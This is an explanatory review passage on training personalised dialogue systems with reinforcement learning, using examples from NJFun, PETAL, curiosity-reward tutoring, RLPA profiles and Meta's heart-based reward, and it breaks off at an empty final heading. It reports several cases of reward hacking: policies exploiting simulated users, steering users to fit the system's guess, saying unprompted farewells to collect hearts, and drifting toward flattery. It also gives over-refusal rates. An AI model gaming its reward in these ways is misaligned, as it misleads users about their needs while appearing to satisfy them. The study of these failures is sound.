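# Personalised dialogue systems trained by reinforcement learning: methods, safety risks and formal limits

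## Personalised dialogue and why reinforcement learning is used for it

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text. Some serve one task, such as finding a restaurant or a loan. Others, such as chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), will talk about anything. An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Personalisation means making a system's replies depend on who the user is, and not only on what the user has just asked. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Developers use it for personalised dialogue because the value of a reply often shows only several turns later. The risk is that training strengthens whatever raises the score, and with some users flattery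 or pressure will raise it.

Two customers who ask a bank's chat assistant for a car loan may need different replies. Ana has had a car loan before, knows what she wants and needs only a short recommendation. Ben has never borrowed money, and his request for "a loan for a car" leaves out nearly everything that decides which loan would suit him, so the assistant needs to ask him a question. Den Hengst, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2019) simulated a similar situation in *Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialogue Management*. Finance specialists had told them that a major factor in how to talk to a customer is whether the customer already holds a similar product. Their simulated experts always stated three requirements for the product they wanted, while their simulated laypeople stated one to three.

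### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs its problem in a standard form, the Markov decision process (MDP). For a conversation, the parts are these:

- The state is everything about the conversation so far that bears on what to do next. For an LLM this is usually the whole transcript; older systems compress it to a handful of features.
- The action is the system's next reply, or type of reply, such as "ask for the price range".
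- The transition probabilities describe how the user is likely to respond, and therefore which state comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.
- The reward is a number that the system receives after each action.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

A dialogue policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. Many algorithms do this by estimating the value Q of taking action a in state s:

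Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the system can do afterwards, averaged over the ways the user might respond.

### What the system cannot observe

The transcript leaves out much that affects how Ben will react. He may never mention his budget, his patience this evening or his grasp of interest rates. If he is speaking rather than typing, the transcript will also contain recognition errors. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts word error rates at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as cars and public places.

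Researchers often model dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and uses it to choose its actions. In Young and colleagues' version, the hidden state contains the user's goal, what the user actually said (rather than the speech recogniser's output) and the dialogue history. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LLMs by adding a hidden user type. After each user response, the system updates its belief in each type in proportion to how likely a user of that type was to give that response.

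Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank's assistant starts with even odds that a customer is experienced, like Ana, or new to borrowing, like Ben. It asks whether the customer wants a fixed or a variable rate, a question to which 90% of experienced customers and 30% of newcomers would name one. The customer says "fixed". The assistant's estimate of the probability that the customer is experienced rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The assistant has learned which rate the customer wants and gained some evidence that they are experienced.

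Mood is harder to fit into this scheme than goals are. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) lists mood and tiredness among the factors that alter real users' behaviour and that experimenters can hardly control. Wan and colleagues assume that the user's type stays fixed throughout a conversation, so their model doesn't cover a user who loses patience halfway through unless "type" is defined in advance to include that change.

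### Why one reply is too small a unit

*Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* (2018) describes a simple reward supplied by PyDial, a toolkit for dialogue research. The system receives −1 for every turn, and +20 at the end if within 20 turns the user finds a match or learns that none exists. A seven-turn dialogue therefore earns 20 − 7 = 13 if it succeeds and −7 if it fails.

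Suppose the bank's assistant can either recommend a loan immediately or ask one clarifying question first. The table gives invented chances of success and the expected total reward from that point on, without discounting.

| Customer | Recommend at once | Ask, then recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% success, 18.0 | 97% success, 17.4 |
| Ben | 60% success, 11.0 | 90% success, 16.0 |

Asking Ben a question gives a reward of −1 on the next turn, whereas an immediate recommendation gives 11 on average. Over two turns, however, asking first gives an average total reward that is five higher, because the recommendation that follows is more likely to succeed. With this reward, a question is worth asking whenever it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. It raises the chance by 30 percentage points for Ben and only two for Ana, so it is worth asking only Ben.

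If half the customers are like Ana and half like Ben, a policy that always recommends at once averages 14.5, one that always asks first averages 16.7, and one that asks only customers like Ben averages 17.0. On these figures, most of the gain comes from looking ahead and a little comes from personalisation. Discounting can remove the gain from looking ahead, because the value of asking Ben is −1 + 17γ, which falls below the 11 from recommending at once when the discount factor γ is under about 0.7.

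The same difficulty arises in LLM training. Annotators usually see a conversation and rank candidate replies for the next turn only. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this favours complete but presumptuous answers over clarifying questions. They had a simulated user answer the clarifying question and assigned the preference only after the model's next reply. Across three base models, this raised F1, a measure of overlap between the answers given and the answers users expected, by 4 to 5%.

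*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates the next few turns of conversation for each candidate reply, with an LLM playing the user, and scores the resulting conversation for task success, length and engagement. In the paper's study, 201 crowd workers wrote documents with an assistant's help, and the method raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

Some of that benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning. In Wu and colleagues' simulated document task, instructing the base model to ask follow-up questions raised its score for similarity to the target text from 32.2 to 35.0, while the best trained version reached 38.5. But the instructed model also asked questions when nothing needed clarifying, which would annoy Ana.

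### The case for trial and error, and its price

The obvious alternative to reinforcement learning is to train the system to copy recorded conversations. Casanueva and colleagues raise three objections: the recorded conversations may not be good, copying a reply ignores its effect on the rest of the dialogue, and no collection covers every situation. Personalisation makes the problem harder, since nobody has written down the correct reply to Ben, and the reply that suited Ana is a poor model for him. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for how the dialogue went, not examples of correct replies.

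Users also change over time. Den Hengst and colleagues note that a bank's customers typically have different intentions each time they make contact, with long gaps in between, so preferences estimated from earlier conversations soon become outdated. A system that keeps learning can in principle adapt to such changes, but a policy that is no longer being trained can adapt only to those that show up in its state or belief.

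Reinforcement learning requires someone to supply a reward, and training does not account for anything the reward omits. If the bank used PyDial's reward, for example, the reward would not reflect whether Ben can afford the loan. The system also has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know, some of them bad. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability and otherwise take the action currently estimated to be best.

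Exploration takes many conversations. Young and colleagues report that some standard methods need around 100,000 dialogues to optimise a policy for a practical system, far more than volunteers will provide, so developers train on simulated users. They warn that policies become extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in the simulator. A policy can score very well against the simulator that trained it and then do poorly in field trials. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. It is a reason to be cautious about the results above that rely on simulated users.

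### NJFun: an early test with real users

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2002) avoided simulation. Its system, NJFun, was a telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller, but its speech recogniser often made errors. Designers disagreed about whether such a system should open with "How may I help you?" or a narrower prompt, and about when it should read a fact back for confirmation. The team used reinforcement learning to make those choices and set the rest by hand.

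NJFun described the conversation with only seven features, including the recogniser's confidence and the number of attempts so far. This kept the problem small, with 62 possible states. The system had two options in 42 of those states, so there were 2⁴² possible policies, over four trillion.

For training, 54 AT&T employees worked through up to six tasks each, making 311 complete calls. NJFun chose at random wherever it had a choice, and the team had designed the options so that any sequence of them made sense to a caller. The team then counted in the logs how often each action in each state led to each next state, used these counts to estimate an MDP, and solved it with the equation for Q above. The reward, given only at the end of a call, was +1 if NJFun had queried its database with exactly the right three facts and −1 otherwise. Then 21 other employees made 124 calls to a version that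 used the learned policy.

After training, task completion, which the reward measured, rose from 52% to 64%, just short of significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.059). A more lenient measure that gave partial credit improved significantly (p = 0.029). Callers' own ratings, including how easy the system was and whether they would use it again, did not change significantly.

Random choice is a weak baseline, so Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five hand-designed ones, using the training calls that happened to match each policy. It beat four of them at or near statistical significance. Its lead over the fifth, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, was not significant. These comparisons used between 5 and 15 calls per policy and were biased in favour of the learned policy, because it was computed from the same calls. Its average reward, on a scale from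 −1 to 1, was 0.67 on those calls and 0.274 with the new callers.

NJFun used one policy for everybody, and its state held no information about the caller. With the learned policy, completion rose from 46% to 69% on callers' last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on their first two, although the drop was not significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that the learned policy slightly favoured practised callers. The tasks came in a fixed order, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of particular tasks. If Singh and colleagues are right, a single policy can raise the average without helping newcomers, or even while harming them.

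### Reward models and learning from human feedback

NJFun could compute its reward because the researchers had set the tasks and knew the right answers. This isn't possible in open conversation, so the reward usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate a reply. Annotators compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score r such that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Reinforcement learning then trains the LLM to produce replies that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The feedback usually comes from paid annotators. The reward can also be taken from users' own reactions, but this carries its own risks.

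A single reward model for everyone combines people's different preferences into one score. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a question first. The formula then gives the short answer a score about 0.4 higher, without recording that two groups disagreed. Maximising this score pushes the system towards short answers for everybody, including Ben. Wan and colleagues make this criticism of standard RLHF. In their simulated lessons, with a reward that took no account of the student, a teacher model could persist with hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories.

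### Where the adaptation is stored

A system can keep what it has learned about its users in three places: weights that all users share, parameters that belong to one user, and memory that it places in the model's context.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. When feedback changes weights that all users share, it can change the replies every user receives. A model with shared weights can still personalise its replies if its input includes information about the user. One of den Hengst and colleagues' two designs did this by feeding a description of the user into a single policy.

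Systems that keep separate parameters for each user usually keep only a few. Several current methods, for instance, represent a person's preferences as a short list of numbers. The other design by den Hengst and colleagues did something similar for groups, with a separate policy for each customer segment. This prevents habits that suit Ana's group from affecting the replies Ben's group receives, but it leaves each policy with fewer conversations to learn from.

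Memory in the context is text that the system adds to the model's input, such as a user profile with the line "has had a car loan, prefers one-line answers". Unlike adapting shared weights or per-user parameters, adding a line of memory takes no further training, and deleting the line removes its influence on later conversations. How the model uses the line still depends on its earlier training. Given a note that Ben worries about money, a model rewarded for customer approval may reassure him, while one rewarded for a suitable loan would ask what he can afford to repay.

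## How a dialogue policy is made to depend on the user

The simplest way to make a policy depend on the user is to add a fact about the user to its input. For the bank's assistant, the fact could be whether the customer has had a loan before. More complex designs learn separate parameters for each user, or train the system to find out about the user during the conversation.

### User features and separate policies for groups

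In the bank experiments by den Hengst and colleagues, a pair of numbers marked each customer as a layperson or an expert. One design added this pair to the input of a single policy for all customers, and the other trained a separate policy for each group.

The single policy has to discover from rewards alone that the label matters, while separate policies require somebody to choose the groups in advance.

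The team compared the designs on four product-search tasks: restaurants in two cities, laptops and financial products. They tested each task under six conditions, which differed in the rate of recognition errors, the friendliness of the user and the restrictions on the system's actions, for a total of 24 tests. All users were simulated, and each learned policy was trained on 4,000 dialogues. The reward, taken from PyDial, was 20 points for success, minus one point per turn. The table shows the average reward for a hand-written policy and for the most successful learning method, a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value Q with a neural network. The finance column averages the six finance tests.

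| Policy | All 24 tests | Finance only |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 6.12 | 4.58 |
| DQN, no user information | 7.28 | 7.80 |
| DQN, user group in the input | 7.09 | 7.37 |
| DQN, one policy per group | 6.35 | 6.13 |

The learned policies beat the hand-written rules, but adding the user group to the DQN's input did not improve its performance on average. The DQN with this input beat the one without it in only 9 of the 24 tests. In finance, the lead over the hand-written rules also overstates the benefit of learning, because the designers had written those rules for other domains.

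The hand-written policy had a particular weakness with laypeople. After an unclear answer, it asked the customer to confirm the most likely value, which does not help if the customer has no preference on that point. A learned policy can move on to another question. It may not need a label to do so, since a customer like Ben soon shows what he cannot answer, and this could explain why the label added so little. Den Hengst and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that they had not tuned the network for the personalised version of the task.

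Separate policies did help a different learner, raising its average reward from 5.54 to 6.03. This learner needs fewer dialogues, so splitting users into groups looks more attractive when the learner needs less data.

### A shared value function with a small personal part

A group label cannot record that one customer always orders the same coffee. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Personalizing a Dialogue System with Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, built a coffee-ordering system called PETAL that learns such habits for each customer. It splits the value of a reply a, after conversation history h, into two parts:

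Q(h, a) = Q_shared(h, a) + w · Σ p(c)

The shared part covers what works with every customer, such as not asking for payment before the order is complete. In the personal part, c is a choice proposed in the reply, such as "americano", and p(c) is the estimated probability that this customer wants it. The sum runs over the drink, temperature, size and address, leaving out anything the customer has already settled. The weight w, which is the same for all customers, sets how much a customer's habits count.

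Suppose a customer orders an americano on 80% of visits and has it sent to the same address on 90%. A reply that proposes both the drink and the address gains 0.8w + 0.9w = 1.7w from the personal part. Asking "What's your address?" gains nothing from that part because the question doesn't propose a drink or an address.

The shared part has about 85,000 parameters, and each customer adds fewer than 100 personal parameters. Mo and colleagues trained the shared part on 1,859 real conversations with 52 customers of a coffee-ordering service. They then copied it for each of 20 other customers and trained the copy further, along with the personal parameters, on that customer's earlier conversations, about 11 per customer.

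In the test, PETAL had to pick the reply that staff had actually sent from among random alternatives. It did better than six other methods, including one trained on all users' data without a personal component. When one customer asked for a cup of coffee, the unpersonalised method scored a delivery to the wrong address higher than the customer's usual order (0.99 against 0.86), while PETAL scored the usual order higher (1.36 against 0.92).

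These customers were real, but none of them spoke to PETAL, and random replies are easy to beat. Mo and colleagues also ran live conversations with five simulated customers, who followed their own preferences 80% of the time and otherwise ordered at random. After 20 training dialogues per customer, PETAL had the highest success rate and the shortest conversations of the methods compared.

The personal part is small because it stores little. It treats a user's choices as independent, so it cannot represent somebody who drinks americano at work and mocha at home. It also cannot store a preference about how the system should talk. At the bank, it could learn which loan term Ana usually picks, but not that Ben needs the terms explained.

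PETAL received a reward of 0.3 when a customer accepted a suggestion, −0.2 when the customer declined it, and 1 when the customer proceeded to payment. The reward is therefore the same whether a customer accepts the usual order out of habit or because they really want it.

### Rewarding questions that reveal the user

PETAL needs a customer's earlier conversations, and den Hengst and colleagues' designs need the user's group label before the conversation starts. Wan and colleagues' method needs neither after training. It trains an LLM to find out the user's type and adapt to it during the same conversation. The weights are the same for every user, and anything the system learns about one person stays in the transcript.

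During training, a separate LLM reads the conversation after each turn and estimates the probability of each user type. The policy then receives a bonus, which Wan and colleagues call a curiosity reward, for any improvement in that estimate:

bonus = p(u*, after the turn) − p(u*, before the turn)

Here u* is the user's true type. If a question raises the estimated probability of the true type from 0.5 to 0.8, the bonus is 0.3. Wan and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 9 before adding it to the main reward, so the question would add 2.7. If the next turn were small talk that left the estimate at 0.8, it would earn no bonus.

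They also tried bonuses based on the accuracy of the estimate at each turn and on the change in certainty, which they measured by entropy. For two user types, their formulas give these values before weighting:

| Bonus | Right type rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | Stays at 0.8 | Right type falls from 0.5 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Accuracy at each turn | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
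| Change in certainty | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

A bonus for accuracy at every turn rewards the system for prolonging the conversation after it has identified the user's type. In the experiments, models with this bonus learned to do so, and the quality of the conversations suffered. A bonus for certainty is the same whether the system becomes confident in the right type or the wrong one. A model with that bonus did well with simulated students who preferred hands-on activities and badly with those who preferred stories. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "controlling behavior", in which the policy tries to make the classifier assign the student to one particular type. This is a form of reward hacking in which the system steers the user to fit its guess.

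In the main test, another LLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared pairs of conversations from simulated lessons. The change-in-accuracy model won 75% of comparisons against ordinary multi-turn RLHF on personalisation, but only 40% on general conversation quality. A version that used the change in log probability did better overall, winning 74% on personalisation and 57.5% on quality.

The bonus for improved accuracy, which has a weight of 9, can change which policy is best. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem under which a bonus of this general form only makes the best policy easier to find, but the theorem applies to an infinite discounted sum. In a conversation that ends, the bonuses add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so a policy that asks good questions gets a larger total bonus. The bonus probably needed to change the best policy, since the main reward in these lessons took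 no account of the student's learning style.

The method requires knowing each student's true type during training, which is easy with simulated students but hard with real ones. Two learning styles are also a very small set of types. Wan and colleagues designed a harder task, in which a fitness adviser talks to users who each have 20 attributes, only five of which are relevant to the best exercise plan. The April 2025 version of their paper reports results on this task only for a scripted adviser, which succeeded 88% of the time.

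### Building a profile turn by turn

*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) presents RLPA, a method in which the model writes out a profile of the user before each reply. The profile has ten fields, including age, occupation, marital status, interests and personality. Training rewards both the profile and the reply.

The profile reward compares the inferred profile with the true one:

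profile reward = 2 × (correct entries) / (entries inferred + entries in the true profile)

Suppose Ben's true profile has ten entries and the model lists five, four of them correct. The reward is 8/15, or about 0.53. Adding another guess would raise the expected reward if it had more than a 27% chance of being right. The formula therefore rewards the model for adding details even when they are more likely to be wrong than right, and a wrong entry can mislead later replies once the system is in use.

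An LLM judge checks whether the reply suits the inferred profile and meets five criteria: naturalness, relevance, logic, engagement and informativeness. A reply that fails any one of them scores zero. Because the judge uses the inferred profile, a reply that suits a mistaken profile can still score well. Only the profile reward depends on the facts about the user.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on 74 simulated users from ALOE, a benchmark for personalised conversation. Training raised the model's average score over ten turns from 8.0 to 73.4 out of 100. The score reached 66.2 with the reply reward alone and 45.5 with the profile reward alone, so most of the gain came from rewarding the replies. On another 74 simulated users, whose profiles had different fields, RLPA scored 52.7.

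The scores at each turn complicate this result. Every test conversation opened with the user saying "Hello", which reveals nothing about them, but RLPA scored 62 on its first reply, against 14 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. RLPA had probably learned an opening that the judge rated highly for almost any user. GPT-4o scored higher from the third turn to the ninth, when users had revealed something to adapt to. It also had the higher average on both sets of users, although Zhao and colleagues claim in their abstract that RLPA surpasses it.

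A test in which the user's preferences changed at the sixth turn gives better evidence of adaptation. RLPA scored 70 on that turn and had recovered to 82 by the ninth. A version of the same small model trained only on fixed pairs of better and worse replies fell from 72 to 26. In a separate test with 70-turn conversations, RLPA's profile score rose from 9 at the first turn to 53 at the fiftieth, close to the maximum given what the simulated users had revealed by then.

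### Adapting without changing the weights

GPT-4o had no special training for this task. Zhao and colleagues used a procedure called self-critic, in which the model drafts a reply, checks it against preferences the user has already expressed, and rewrites it. They also tried this and other prompting methods on the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, with the original 74 simulated users.

| Method on the same small model | Average score |
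|---|---|
| No help | 8.0 |
| Reminder to respect the user's preferences | 17.0 |
| Five most similar earlier exchanges added to the input | 28.7 |
| Self-critic | 52.4 |
| Training on example replies | 44.3 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 45.3 |
| RLPA | 73.4 |

Self-critic outperformed both kinds of training on recorded data, but the model must write a draft and a critique before each final reply. Self-critic scored 74.6 with GPT-4o. Prompting may therefore be a reasonable alternative to reinforcement learning for developers with access to a stronger model, at least by this judge's standard.

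Adding earlier exchanges did less well, possibly because the system chose those most similar to the user's latest message, and similarity is a poor guide to relevance. If Ben asks about interest rates, the most useful thing to retrieve may be his remark last month that percentages confuse him without an example in pounds. A system could learn a correction to the similarity ranking for each user, moving an item up when replies that used it turned out well. This would not change the language model's weights, but it would need signals of success from each user, and a single user supplies few.

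A system with frozen weights can also improve its memory directly by asking Ben a question before it acts, when its notes do not show what he wants, and by storing his correction if it gets something wrong. Questions and corrections take up his time, and he can correct only the mistakes he notices. Ana could easily correct an assistant that assumed the wrong loan term, but Ben might not know that it had assumed anything.

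### How a reward model can work against personalisation

Whether training helps depends on which replies the reward model scores highly. The main reward in Wan and colleagues' lesson experiments could not distinguish a lesson that suited the student from an equally fluent one that did not. The model trained on this reward alone lost most comparisons on personalisation but won most on general quality. The quality result is partly an artefact, because the prompt used to judge quality had also been used to produce the reward model's preference data.

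Giving the judge a user profile fixes this problem, but the judge must also be asked a sensible question. Zhao and colleagues instruct their judge to play a social media user who has just made a new contact, and to decide whether that user would want to keep talking. In a worked example in the instructions, a keen cook mentions a failed soufflé and the reply explains the common causes of failure. The instructions describe the reply as relevant and logical, but give it a score of zero because it reads like an article and is a little dull.

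That standard may be right for casual chat but would be a poor one for a bank. A clear explanation of what Ben would owe each month could fail for being boring, while a friendly question about the car he has in mind would pass. Training on the judge's scores would push the assistant away from what Ben needs, even though the judge would have an exact description of him.

Zhao and colleagues checked the judge by asking people to re-score 300 replies from training, and they agreed with the judge on 87% of them. Of the 145 replies that the judge had approved, people rejected 21. The people used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied those criteria fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the criteria measure what is good for the user. The test scores have the same weakness, because testing used the same evaluation prompt as training, though with a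 stronger model as the judge.

### What simulated users cannot show

All of these results come from simulated users, except those from PETAL's coffee orders. The coffee-order data is also limited because it records only how customers responded to the replies staff sent, not how they would have responded to different ones.

How much personalisation helps in a simulation depends on how different its designers made the users. Den Hengst and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base the behaviour of their two groups, laypeople and experts, on real data. Personalisation will help less if real laypeople and experts differ less than the simulated ones. The simulation also leaves out any differences that nobody programmed, such as how soon each group gives up.

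LLMs make more varied simulated users, but they don't always stay in character. Zhao and colleagues found that the simulated user struggled to keep a consistent persona after ten turns with ALOE's original instructions, so they rewrote them. Three annotators then gave GPT-4o-mini, the LLM Zhao and colleagues chose, an average of 4.0 out of 5 for coherence, stability, initiative and fit to its persona. The annotators judged conversations of only five turns, while training conversations ran to ten. GPT-4o-mini also judged replies during training, so any quirk in how it models natural conversation could influence both the user's behaviour and the reward.

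A simulated conversation also has no later consequences unless someone writes them into the simulation. Otherwise, a simulated Ben can accept a loan but will never miss a repayment or come to rely on the assistant's approval over several months.

Whether a policy learns to flatter can depend on how the simulated user and the judge are set up. Zhao and colleagues instructed their simulated user to object to excessive flattery, and their judge gives lower scores to replies that offer only shallow praise. Both discourage the policy from flattering people. Many real users may enjoy flattery, so the same algorithm could learn to flatter more if it were trained on their reactions.

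## Rewards taken from users' reactions

A company that runs a popular chatbot can learn from real users' reactions instead of simulating users. People tap a heart or a thumbs-down, rephrase a question that the system misunderstood, or stop writing. Developers usually train a model to predict these reactions and use its predictions as rewards, because reinforcement learning has to score replies that no user has seen yet.

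### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart emoji. About 0.1% of replies receive one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on these hearts.

The team wanted a reaction that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Their evidence for the link was retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. If half of users would otherwise stay, that is a rise to about 52%. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

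These figures account for first-day use of the chatbot, but they are still correlations. People who enjoy a chatbot probably give more hearts and also come back more often, so training a model to collect hearts may not keep users any longer. Han and colleagues note that retention is harder to model because it takes so long to observe. Hearts therefore serve partly as a faster substitute for retention, which is the commercial goal.

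The team trained the reward model, called P[Love], on a million replies from live conversations, each labelled 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of hearts in this data to 10%, about a hundred times the real share, so that the model had enough positive examples. This inflates the model's estimates, so a reply with an ordinary 0.1% chance of a heart gets an estimate of roughly 10%. In principle the inflation does not change how replies rank, and training needs only the ranking.

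On later conversations, P[Love] scored a reply that received a heart above one that did not in about 85% of random pairs. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score of each version's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to help decide which versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

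Hearts are harder to interpret than annotators' ratings because a user sees only one reply to a prompt, while an annotator compares two. A reward model trained on hearts must therefore separate the effect of the reply from that of the rest of the conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by discarding one reply from each pair in a public set of annotator preferences. Accuracy fell by only 3%, but the labels still came from comparing two replies, so the test did not reproduce how users give hearts.

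The team then trained the LLM Llama 3 70B with three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both based on annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third, P[Love], had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward scored replies to its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the best-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

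All users receive the same trained model, and P[Love] takes the conversation as input but no user profile. Users' reactions therefore shape the policy through the reward, but the policy has no stored information that would help it treat Ana and Ben differently.

### What the live test found

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the results with offline measurements.

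| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, and a few users could have given many of the hearts.

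Helpfulness and safety both got worse in Han and colleagues' measurements, although their introduction states that the method maintained them. The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Under the preference formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 between the scores of two replies means that annotators would prefer the better one about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point at both weights.

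Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight also wrote farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user was not leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

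This reward hacking stems from a correlation in the training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation that went well. Suppose Ana gets the loan she wanted and the bank's assistant says goodbye. She taps the heart on that message because of the loan, so the farewell earns the reward. A policy trained on such data could then say goodbye to another customer, Ben, before asking what he can afford.

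Using separate prompt sets may have made this worse. The helpfulness reward was not applied to the prompts scored by P[Love], so it did not directly penalise the early farewells that P[Love] encouraged there. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply also scores well on helpfulness, which would replace a fixed weight with a constraint.

### Refusals and facts

Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so P[Love] gave low scores to some refusals that were appropriate. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this made little difference. They left the cases in and relied on the safety reward to offset them.

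P[Love] also distinguished poorly between true and false answers. Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but somebody who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. Ben could give a heart to a clear, friendly explanation that understates the interest on his loan. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Learning from what users write next

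A heart reaction carries much less information than a user's next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user repeated an earlier request with a correction, clarification or other feedback, and after the fifth turn this share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all the messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

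Jin and colleagues developed two ways to learn from conversations with users, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In both, an LLM first summarises a user's past conversations as a persona, a short profile in ordinary language.

The first method, user-guided rewrites, uses the content of the user's feedback. Suppose Ben asks what a loan would cost and, after the model answers, writes, "Can you give me that in pounds?" The model rewrites its answer to meet this request. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original answer less likely, given Ben's persona and the conversation up to that point. The model should learn to give Ben amounts in pounds without being asked.

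The other method, user-based rewards, works even when the user sent no feedback. The model generates 64 candidate replies, and an existing reward model scores them with the user's persona in its input. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the preferred and rejected examples. A one-line answer can therefore be preferred for Ana and rejected for Ben, a difference P[Love] could not produce based on their past conversations. Ana and Ben never react to these candidates, so the reward is the reward model's prediction of what people with their personas would like.

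To test both methods, Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users and held back each user's last five conversations. An LLM judge compared new replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often the judge preferred the replies from each version of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller LLM, when it had a persona in its input.

| Training | Fit to persona | Following the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
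| No further training | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Reward that ignores the persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

The reward that did not use the persona produced most of the improvement, even in fit to the persona. Making the reward depend on the user added another eight percentage points in persona fit and about four overall.

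Ten people also judged 50 turns each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama model in 72.6% of cases, and the model trained with user-based rewards to the original in 74.0%. However, they were judging replies to somebody else's messages. The reported comparisons were only with the original model, so these results cannot separate the effect of the persona from that of ordinary reward training.

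To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant replies to fit them. The feedback in the training data was therefore a reaction to ChatGPT's original replies, which the model never saw. The data was also fixed, so no user talked to a trained model and reacted to it, and the experiment could not have shown whether live use would produce anything like Meta's farewells.

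Users' messages needed heavy filtering because some asked for harmful content or contradicted the user's earlier requests. Training on rewrites raised the overall win rate by over 20 percentage points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. One filter discards any rewrite that the persona-based reward model scores below the original reply, so a user's correction can be excluded from training on the basis of that model's score.

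*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on grades for the satisfaction expressed in users' follow-up messages. When a message expresses no attitude, such as "Okay, next question", the grading instructions allow the grader to judge the quality of the assistant's reply. Some of the apparent user feedback is therefore the grader's own opinion.

### Rewards for keeping the user talking

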